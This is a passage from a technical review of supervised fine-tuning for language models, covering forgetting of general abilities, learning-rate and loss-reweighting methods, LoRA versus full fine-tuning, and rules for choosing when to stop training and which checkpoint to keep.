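Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, so they measure forgetting as the increase in the bits needed for general text. They approximate each update as a blend of the model's current probabilities, $q$, and those in the new data, $p$:

$$q_{\text{new}}(a) \propto q(a)^{1-\lambda}\,p(a)^{\lambda}$$

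Here $a$ is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is the size of the step, which grows with the learning rate. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one of them has a probability of 1% under the model and 90% in the new data. A step of $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the model's probability for that token to about 2%, while a step of 0.5 raises it to about 23%.

For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they show that forgetting is at most

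$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so they reduce this limit without bringing it to zero. They also need more updates to reach the same improvement. The argument therefore favours many small updates over a few large ones.

Hard tokens, meaning those to which the model assigned low probability, contribute most to the limit. If $s$ is the average number of hard tokens per example, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so quadrupling the number of hard tokens halves it. A label has fewer hard tokens than a page of reasoning, which would explain the ESCI result. But the argument gives only an upper limit on forgetting in a simplified model of training, and it doesn't determine which learning rate a developer should choose.

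It did suggest a method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which reduces the influence of hard tokens. If the model gives a training token probability $p$, TALR multiplies its loss by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

with a minimum weight of 0.01. The setting $\tau$ is the median of the examples' average losses in the current batch. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. Hard tokens gain weight as the model learns them.

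Lin and colleagues compared TALR with other ways of limiting forgetting. L2 regularization penalizes distance from the original weights, weight averaging blends the original and fine-tuned weights, and FLOW gives less weight to whole examples that the original model found hard. The figures are averages over the same three models, in percent:

| Method | MedCalc, rate $10^{-6}$ | General tests, rate $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General tests, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
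|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularization | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR scored 12 points higher than ordinary SFT on the general tests and less than two points lower on MedCalc. Lowering the rate worked better than TALR. Ordinary SFT at $10^{-6}$ scored 19 points higher on the general tests than TALR at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and less than a point lower on MedCalc.

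### What a low learning rate costs

A low learning rate may teach too little when the task requires new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on facts about invented authors, chemistry questions or instructions in Galician. For the low-rate runs, they chose the highest rate that kept average forgetting on four general tests below two points. Small MMLU changes in those runs are therefore partly a result of how the rate was chosen, and it is more informative to look at how much the low rate hurt performance on the new task.

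Each cell below gives the new-task score, with the change in MMLU in brackets. The Galician score is the percentage of comparisons, adjusted for ties, in which a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's language at least as good as the original's.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary SFT | Low learning rate | LoRA | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Qwen3-4B | 83.5 (−19.6) | 65.8 (−3.2) | 82.3 (−9.2) | 83.3 (−0.8) |
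| Invented authors | Llama-3-8B | 83.3 (−3.6) | 69.5 (+0.9) | 82.0 (−3.8) | 84.3 (−2.6) |
| Chemistry | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 (−17.3) | 56.7 (+3.1) | 51.7 (−5.6) | 65.0 (+0.6) |
| Chemistry | Llama-3-8B | 55.8 (−5.2) | 51.7 (+1.1) | 53.3 (−6.3) | 56.7 (+1.6) |
| Galician | Qwen3-4B | 89.0 (−10.4) | 77.5 (−0.4) | 90.5 (−2.1) | 90.0 (−5.1) |
| Galician | Llama-3-8B | 97.0 (−4.2) | 94.0 (+0.4) | 97.0 (−1.0) | 98.5 (0.0) |

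With the low learning rate, scores were 14 to 18 points lower on the invented-authors task and 3 to 12 points lower on the other tasks. Training with TALR also gave scores at least 20 points below those from ordinary SFT on the invented-authors task, probably because TALR gives less weight to hard tokens, such as unfamiliar names and facts. But these runs lasted at most five epochs, whereas Lin and colleagues trained for 20, so some of the low-rate runs might have caught up with more training.

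FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, changes the learning rate during training. They show that, for small updates, the rise in loss on old tasks from one update is at most proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the current training loss. To keep this product steady, they set

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{L}}$$

using a running average of the loss and a cap on the rate. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. An ordinary schedule does nearly the opposite, since it reaches its peak soon after the warm-up, when the loss is still high. That could help to explain why Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting so early in training.

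Across the six experiments, ordinary SFT lowered MMLU by about 10 points on average, while FINCH lowered it by about one and scored similarly or better on the new tasks. A method's developers have an incentive to tune it well, and FINCH still lowered MMLU by 5 points in one case. But the comparison shows that a model can learn a task just as well with far less forgetting, so the large losses weren't necessary for learning it.

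### Models pretrained for longer

In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B lost between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many MMLU points as Llama-3-8B after ordinary SFT. The two models differ in many ways, including how long they were pretrained, which might matter here. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extra pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning even though it makes the base model better.

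"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports experiments on OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Several of these checkpoints were fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% below the 2.3-trillion-token one on several standard tests, and 3% below it at following instructions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The tests included science questions and everyday reasoning, but the main results don't include MMLU.

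Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change in the weights does more damage to a model that has been pretrained for longer. To test the idea, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2\Sigma)$$

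$\gamma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Sigma$ scales it to the spread of the weights before pretraining. For a given $\gamma$, noise raised perplexity on web text (the exponential of the average loss) more the longer the models had been pretrained. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later, sensitivity grew faster and the noisy model got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and at higher rates the decline began earlier in pretraining.

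The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. The lower rates might have made them more sensitive, independently of the amount of text. The experiments with small models avoid this problem by lowering every model's learning rate to zero, but those models are far smaller than any that developers would normally fine-tune. Both objections appear in the paper.

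The other objection is that 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model might not start to decline until around 17 trillion tokens. But nobody has shown that it does, so the OLMo-1B result is better treated as a warning about small, heavily pretrained models than as a general rule.

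### Answers close to the model's own

Training changes a model less when its own answers would already resemble the training answers. For each token in a training answer, the loss pushes up the token's score, which the model converts into a probability $p$, by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.05 for a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.95, and 0.99 for one that it gives 0.01. In the second case, the changes to the weights may also affect answers to unrelated questions.

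Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) developed this idea in *RL's Razor*. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at similar performance on the new task. They found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on that task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it can reinforce only answers the model already sometimes gives, while SFT can train the model to give answers it would never have written.

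Lin and colleagues list *RL's Razor* among the studies that found severe forgetting after SFT, perhaps partly because they used high learning rates. Those rates could have exaggerated the advantage of reinforcement learning, but this doesn't undermine the idea that moving a model further from its starting point causes more forgetting.

Training can have a high loss without moving the model far. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (May 2026) found that training models to continue lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-8B caused less harm than training them on other models' chat answers. Arbitrary numbers are hard to predict, so their loss stays high, but one model's numbers probably look much like another's and contain no new style of reasoning to copy.

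Self-distillation tries to get some of the benefit of a model's own answers while still using reference answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the reference answer in its prompt. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested two versions. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which comes from earlier work, the student writes an answer and learns from the teacher's probabilities along it. In their own method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), the student learns along the reference answer, so it doesn't have to write anything during training. At each token, GCD minimizes the KL divergence

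$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

where $\pi_T(v)$ and $\pi_\theta(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which the teacher puts all its probability on the reference token. A GCD teacher might give some to "get" where the reference says "create", so the student has less reason to abandon a reasonable alternative.

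Zhu and colleagues trained models to call software tools or to answer questions about recent news. Each cell after the second column gives new-task accuracy in percent, with the change in MMLU in brackets:

| Model and new task | Accuracy before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tools | 34.0 | 60.8 (−1.06) | 55.7 (−0.35) | 66.3 (−0.74) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, tools | 36.1 | 62.9 (−2.43) | 60.8 (−0.60) | 71.1 (−1.17) |
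| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tools | 52.6 | 66.0 (−0.53) | 35.1 (−0.08) | 67.0 (−0.24) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, tools | 55.7 | 62.9 (−1.57) | 63.9 (−0.69) | 65.0 (−1.33) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, news | 1.5 | 36.8 (−0.59) | 10.3 (−0.33) | 38.0 (−0.26) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, news | 1.0 | 35.5 (−4.09) | 7.8 (−3.15) | 38.8 (−4.39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | 0.3 | 48.3 (−2.00) | 5.8 (−0.46) | 45.8 (−1.25) |

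SDFT preserved MMLU best in six of the seven cases, but often because the model had learned little. Models trained with SDFT barely learned the news, and Llama became worse at using tools. The two Qwen3 models trained on tools give a fairer comparison, because their accuracy with SDFT was within about two points of their accuracy with SFT. They lost less than half as much on MMLU with SDFT. However, SDFT lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 40.8% to 17.1%, while SFT lowered it to 33.1%.

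GCD lowered MMLU scores less than SFT did in six cases, but the average difference was about 0.4 points, roughly the standard error of one MMLU score. Its advantage on the new task was clearer. In the news experiments, Qwen2.5-3B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true statements to common falsehoods, fell from 58.6% to about 37% after both SFT and GCD, while its MMLU score hardly moved.

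An older proposal changes which tokens count towards the training loss. Developers usually leave out the prompt, but Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained models to predict the instructions as well as the answers. This often improved results, including on MMLU, and helped most when the training data paired long instructions with short answers or contained few examples. They attributed the gains to less overfitting.

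### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The usual view of LoRA comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning but learned the new subject less well. LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change, called the rank of the change. Full fine-tuning produced changes with 10 to 100 times the rank that LoRA typically allows.

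More recent results weaken both halves of that view. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In their epoch experiments, IFEval scores fell about as far with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

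Their version of LoRA could change the model more than most versions can. It had a rank of 64, and the number of values it trained was 3% to 13% of the model's parameter count, compared with 0.8% for the rank-16 matrix described earlier. A smaller version might have caused less forgetting. They also measured instruction following rather than knowledge, so their result doesn't directly contradict the older one.

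Prashant and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on MMLU, tuning the learning rate for each method. Scores fell by 4.7 points on average with LoRA and by about 10 with full fine-tuning. Most of LoRA's advantage came from Qwen3-4B, and LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning in two of the three Llama experiments. After the Galician training, Qwen3-4B lost more on IFEval with LoRA (46 points) than with full fine-tuning (25 points). Whether LoRA preserves more of a model's performance therefore depends on the model and the test.

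A fair comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning also requires a suitable learning rate for each. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA worked best at about $10^{-3}$ and full fine-tuning at about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly a 33-fold difference. If a study uses the same rate for both, LoRA can look safe only because it has hardly trained. For instance, Lin and colleagues also tried LoRA on MedCalc, at $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. It reached average accuracies of only 18% and 27%, but those rates are at least 200 times lower than the best LoRA rate O'Neill and colleagues found.

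### Mixing in general data

A developer can also add general examples to the specialist ones. If an update makes the model worse at the general examples, the training loss on them rises, and later updates counteract the change. Luo and colleagues reduced some of LLaMA-7B's drops in MMLU score this way.

Prashant and colleagues describe mixing in the original pretraining data as the most effective remedy for forgetting, but most developers can't do this because the companies behind leading models rarely release all of that data. Developers can instead use text written by the model itself. Generating and filtering this text takes extra computation, and the text can protect only the abilities it covers.

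## How do researchers choose when to stop training?

Researchers usually train for a fixed number of epochs, or save several checkpoints and keep the one that does best on some held-out measure. Stopping at the lowest validation loss often means stopping too early. In one large set of experiments, models chosen this way scored 0.76 points lower than the last checkpoint of the same run. Choosing by the accuracy of written answers avoids that drop but hasn't clearly beaten using the last checkpoint. Most rules are based only on performance on the new task, so a developer who wants to protect a model's MMLU score has to measure it separately.

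### The rules in use

| Stopping rule | What it aims for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | Nothing directly; the number comes from habit or earlier runs | The same number can mean very different amounts of training |
| Lowest validation loss | Accurate probabilities for the reference answers | Written answers often keep improving afterwards |
| Best written answers on held-out prompts | Performance on the trained task | Expensive, and noisy with few prompts |
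| Full memorisation of the training tokens | All the benefit of repeating examples | Can do harm if the examples contain new facts |
| Best average over benchmarks | Good results across the chosen tests | A gain on one test can hide a loss on another |
| Floor on MMLU or another general test | A limit on forgetting | Covers only what that test measures |

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of epochs. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, give two to five as the usual range. But with the same batch size, three epochs on 100,000 examples take 100 times as many updates as three on 1,000, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how much a model will change. A practical advantage of the rule is that the developer keeps a model that has completed its learning-rate schedule.

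### Training past the lowest validation loss

Researchers noticed early on that a model's answers could keep improving after its validation loss had started to rise. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example answers written by people. Validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further training improved both human ratings of the answers and scores from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

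Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a similar choice in *LIMA*. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully selected examples. Perplexity on held-out text got worse while the answers got better, so they used 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points if a checkpoint answers half of them well.

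Neither choice took general knowledge into account. A checkpoint that wrote better answers could have lost several MMLU points without affecting the decision.

Held-out loss can rise while a model's answers improve, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model predicts ten held-out tokens. After one epoch, it gives the reference token a probability of 0.6 in eight cases and 0.3 in the other two, where it prefers a different token. Its average loss is 0.65. After five epochs, it gives the reference token a probability of 0.95 in nine cases and 0.001 in the tenth. The average loss has risen to 0.74, almost all of it from that one token, but the model's first choice now matches the reference nine times instead of eight. If the model always picks the most probable token when it writes, its answers have probably improved.

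Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss still makes sense when the developer wants to use the model's probabilities. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on career histories from three surveys and judged it by its perplexity on people's occupations. Validation loss rose after four to five epochs. The paper compared runs of five, six, eight and ten epochs, keeping the lowest-loss checkpoint from each. On one survey, the test perplexities were all between 8.08 and 8.14, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the longer runs showed no measurable improvement.

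Other developers have settled on a compromise. *PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish language models, says that validation loss was lowest after the first of five epochs. The developers limited later runs to two or three epochs, which is more than the one epoch that minimized loss but far fewer than in the InstructGPT and LIMA runs.

### One run, three choices

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (July 2026), an agent study, gives enough detail to compare several stopping rules on a single run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The model could search up to four times before answering, and it learned from the complete searches and answers of a much larger Qwen model. The researchers planned runs of three, five and seven epochs and tested the checkpoint from every epoch on 3,000 held-out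 questions.

This is the seven-epoch run with one example for each of 1,000 training questions:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |

Validation loss was lowest after epoch 1, so a developer who went by loss would keep a model with 45.4% accuracy. One who went by the held-out answers would keep epoch 6, at 52.1%, and one who had decided on seven epochs in advance would keep epoch 7, at 51.8%. Epochs 6 and 7 differ by nine questions in 3,000, well within the sampling error, but the model chosen by loss is 6.7 points less accurate than epoch 6.

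A developer worried about forgetting might prefer the checkpoint from epoch 3, which is only 0.4 points below the best after less than half the training. A run planned for only three epochs ended at 49.7%, two points lower than that checkpoint. The learning rate fell sooner in the shorter run, so the model had probably learned less by the end.

The pattern was typical. The researchers recorded validation loss for 11 such runs, and it was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of them. The most accurate checkpoint in these 11 runs always came from epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have cost between 2.1 and 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. (A twelfth run, apparently the one without a loss curve, did best at epoch 2, by 0.1 points.)

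Some of this may be specific to agents, which act in several steps. The validation loss measures how well the small model predicts the larger model's next step, given the larger model's earlier searches. In use, the small model has to continue from its own searches, including bad ones, and the loss doesn't measure how well it recovers from the bad ones.

Testing written answers also takes a lot of computation. The three schedules produced 15 checkpoints for each training set, so choosing one meant generating answers to 45,000 questions. The researchers then tested the chosen checkpoint on a separate set of 7,405 questions, so that luck in the choice would not inflate the final score.

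### Can a chosen checkpoint beat the last one?

In the seven-epoch run above, the last checkpoint was almost as good as the best. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined whether choosing a checkpoint is generally worth the effort. They saved 1,038 checkpoints from 75 runs of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 2,700 mathematics or commonsense examples, mostly with LoRA. Most runs lasted about three epochs and the longest about nine.

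In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, but most of that gap seems to come from checkpoints that were worse than the last one. The best checkpoint beat the last by only 0.97 points on average, and some of that was luck. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than using the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32 points lower).

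Chang and colleagues tried two other rules. The first has every checkpoint write answers to the validation questions and keeps the most accurate. The second, checkpoint agreement, doesn't need the correct answers. If $a_t(x)$ is checkpoint $t$'s answer to question $x$, and $a^*(x)$ is the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, the agreement score over $n$ questions is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_t(x_i) = a^*(x_i)]$$

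The checkpoint with the highest score is the one that most often gives the common answer.

Across 81 runs (the 75 plus six with a different learning-rate schedule), the checkpoints chosen by these rules scored 0.74 and 0.90 points higher than those chosen by loss. Neither rule clearly beat using the last checkpoint. The differences were −0.01 and +0.14 points, and both intervals included zero.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with different runs and validation sets. The table shows how many points higher or lower in test accuracy each rule's chosen checkpoint was than the last checkpoint. Results in the first column are based on about 310 validation examples, and those in the other two are based on 1,024.

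| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs | Grade-school mathematics, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate written answers | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.35 |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 | −0.10 |

Only the losses of 0.70 and 0.96 points have intervals that exclude zero. The commonsense runs are the most convincing, because Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training those models. They designed the analysis in the first column after the runs had finished, and they reused existing runs for the third column.

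Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to the full set raised the accuracy of checkpoints chosen by written answers by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense. With 32 questions, the chosen mathematics checkpoint was 0.31 points less accurate than the last one. The interval for that difference includes zero, but choosing a checkpoint with a very small validation set could be worse than using the last one.

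Results also varied between models and training setups. In the mathematics runs, choosing when to stop based on written answers helped in 9 of the 19 combinations of model and setup and hurt in the other 10.

These results don't show that long training is harmless. The learning rate fell steadily in these runs, so only the last checkpoint got the full schedule. The tests covered the kind of task the models had trained on and didn't include MMLU. Researchers who keep the last checkpoint also still have to decide how long the run should be.

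### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

A checkpoint that comes first on a test will usually do less well on new questions, because some of its lead was luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and take the same test of $n$ questions. For any two of them, there is a share $d$ of the questions that exactly one gets right. If their remaining errors are independent, the best of the ten will beat the last checkpoint by an average of about

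$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With $d = 10\%$ and 500 questions, that is a lead of 1.5 points, although no checkpoint is really better than another.

Chang and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their test questions in half, 200 times for each run. Each time, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other, so nearly all the apparent gain came from reusing the questions. The inflation was smaller for checkpoint agreement, which gained 0.28 points on the half used for choosing and lost 0.03 on the other. That rule uses the questions but not the correct answers, so luck has less influence on which checkpoint it selects.

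The same problem arises if a developer picks a checkpoint by its MMLU score and then reports that score. Under the assumptions above, the best of ten checkpoints would score about 0.3 points too high on the full test and 2.4 points too high on a sample of 200 questions, so the developer would understate the drop. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

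### Choosing by an average

Some researchers choose the checkpoint with the best average score across several benchmarks. Wu, Cai and colleagues did this in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) to get starting models for preference-training experiments. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5-Instruct models for ten epochs on 76,000 reasoning examples and tested the checkpoint from each epoch on eight mathematics benchmarks.

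No checkpoint of the 1.5- or 3-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the original, so the researchers went back to the original models. This is a good reason to include the original model in any such comparison, whatever the stopping rule.

The 7-billion-parameter model did best after epoch 5. Its average was higher than the original model's, so someone who saw only the average would have missed that its score fell from 37.1% to 28.3% on Minerva Math and from 46.5% to 42.4% on College Math. Stopping at a different epoch wouldn't have prevented these losses, since the best scores at any point in training were 29.4% on Minerva Math and 43.2% on College Math.

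The benchmarks also count equally in the average, although they differ in size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and College Math has 2,818, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 94 College Math problems. Adding MMLU as a ninth benchmark would give little protection against a drop in MMLU, because losing eight points there would lower the average by only 0.9 points.

Wu and colleagues used the same eight benchmarks for their final results. This probably made the 7-billion-parameter starting model look slightly better than it was, but it is unlikely to have favoured their own method, because that model was the baseline they compared the method against.

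### When validation loss ranks runs correctly

Validation loss is more useful for choosing training settings than for choosing an epoch. O'Neill and colleagues showed this with 224 single-epoch runs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on their four customer datasets. Within each combination of model, dataset and training method (LoRA or full fine-tuning), the runs differed only in learning rate and batch size. The researchers calculated each model's loss on 200 test examples and used each customer's evaluation to grade the answers it generated to the same prompts.

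They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with better answers. With the four datasets combined, the correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

The link was weakest where the runs had similar losses. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets, the eight runs had losses in a narrow range, and the correlation was close to zero. Validation loss is therefore useful for detecting a bad learning rate but less useful for choosing among settings that all work fairly well.

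This is compatible with the agent study because each of these runs made a single pass over 5,000 examples, so repetition could not make the models overconfident. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs, validation loss rose after about two, but the graded answers did not get worse.

Ranking models by loss also fails between model families. Before fine-tuning, the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the datasets, yet the graders gave the Llama models lower scores.

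Two models can have almost the same validation loss but very different general abilities. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with a falling learning rate and once with a constant one. The falling rate gave a validation loss of 0.14 and an IFEval score of 0.39, while the constant rate gave 0.13 and 0.15. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the low learning rates at the end of a schedule can restore some of the abilities a model has lost. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been trained at those low rates, so its score may overstate the damage that a shorter, complete run would do.

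### What the theory of early stopping covers

Sun and Raskutti offer a mathematical argument for stopping after a few epochs. They treat fine-tuning as learning an unknown target function $f^*$ from $N$ noisy examples, starting from a pretrained model. If $f_\tau$ is the model after $\tau$ training steps, its average squared error on the training inputs has the bound

$$\|f_\tau - f^*\|_N^2 \le B_\tau^2 + V_\tau + D_\tau^2$$

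$B_\tau$ is the part of the target that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks with training. $V_\tau$ comes from fitting the noise in the examples, and it grows. $D_\tau$, which comes from changes in the model that the theory's linear approximation ignores, also grows. The best time to stop is when further learning no longer outweighs the growth of the other two terms. At that point, the error on new examples is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples would halve the limit.

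The proof assumes a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with the weights during fine-tuning. It also assumes that the model predicts a single number, training minimises squared error, and the pretrained model is reasonably close to the target. Instruction fine-tuning instead trains a model to predict a long series of tokens, with a different loss.

Nobody can calculate the ideal stopping time for a real run, because it depends on the unknown target and the amount of noise. Sun and Raskutti recommend stopping when validation loss stops improving. This makes sense in their setting, where validation loss estimates the error the developer wants to reduce, but is less convincing when the aim is good written answers. Sun and Raskutti fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on tasks such as sentence similarity and sentiment classification. Their experiments mainly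 tested which tasks need more data and whether separately learned tasks can be combined, rather than the choice of stopping time.

The theory also links early stopping to ridge regression, a method that penalises large changes from a starting point. Stopping sooner works roughly like a stronger penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. That might limit forgetting, but the theorem covers only the error on the new task, so researchers can't use it to predict MMLU scores.

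### Stopping at full memorisation

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy on the training examples as a signal to stop. Token accuracy is the share of response tokens for which the model's most probable prediction matches the reference, and it rises as the model trains on the same examples repeatedly. In their reasoning experiments, the benefit of further epochs levelled off when token accuracy approached 100%.

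The rule takes little extra computation, because token accuracy can be calculated during training without using held-out examples or generating answers. It shows when repetition has stopped helping, but not whether it has begun to do harm. The model may also never come close to full memorisation in a single pass over a large dataset, and the rule then gives no stopping point.

Full memorisation doesn't guarantee a good model, either. One PLLuM run lasted 200 epochs and reached a training loss near zero, but its benchmark scores were modest. Waiting for full memorisation is riskiest when the examples contain new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on other facts fell as the model learned the unknown ones, so most of that loss has already happened by the time the model has memorised everything.

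### Setting a floor for general ability

Developers can limit forgetting directly by setting a minimum score on a general test. For example, they could reject every checkpoint that scores more than one point below the original model on MMLU, then keep the remaining checkpoint that does best on the new task. Unlike an average of the scores, this rule doesn't let a large gain on the new task make up for a large loss on the general test.

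Prashant and colleagues set a similar limit when they chose their low learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the decline in general instruction following should decide how long to train, since the task score held up for longer, but they don't say how much decline is acceptable.

The floor is less reliable when MMLU is scored on a small sample of questions. Suppose a checkpoint has really lost two points, and the floor allows a loss of only one. On a sample of 200 questions, where the standard error of the drop can be about 2.2 points, the checkpoint would pass about a third of the time. On the full test it would almost never pass.

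A minimum MMLU score is also too narrow a test for a model that has to write answers, because its writing can get worse while MMLU holds steady, as Joshi and colleagues found. Adding IFEval or another test of written answers would catch some of those losses. Developers should also check that a low MMLU score doesn't come from a change in answer format, or the minimum could rule out a checkpoint that has lost no knowledge.

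O'Neill and colleagues examined whether the curvature of the loss around a model's final weights could serve as a warning sign without a general test. Across their epoch runs, models with higher curvature tended to have lower IFEval scores at the same validation loss, but the correlation was only −0.19, too weak to replace testing the ability itself.

If severe forgetting begins early in training, even the first saved checkpoint may fall below the minimum acceptable MMLU score. In that case, lowering the learning rate or changing the training data is more likely to help than stopping sooner.

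## What does a gain from a short training run show?

A gain after a short training run can show that one checkpoint is better than another, which may be all a developer needs to know. It is much weaker evidence that the training recipe is better, or that the dataset or method would still do better in a longer run. In one study, the batch size that led on MMLU for the first 3.75 million training examples ended up slightly behind. Even a single checkpoint's gain may come partly from practice with the test format or from an unfairly low score for the starting model.

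### Three claims from one result

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a base model on dataset A and another on dataset B, for one epoch each, and the copy trained on A scores two points higher. The developer only has to test both copies fairly and on enough questions to show that this checkpoint is better, because that claim is about two fixed sets of weights.

The developer could also claim that the recipe is better. A recipe is everything the developer chose, including the data, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. If the claim is right, repeating both runs with the examples in a different random order should usually give the same winner.

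The strongest claim is that dataset A is better than dataset B. If that is true, A should also give better results with other reasonable settings, in longer runs and with other starting models. One short run on each dataset tests none of this. The same applies to a claim that one training method is better than another.

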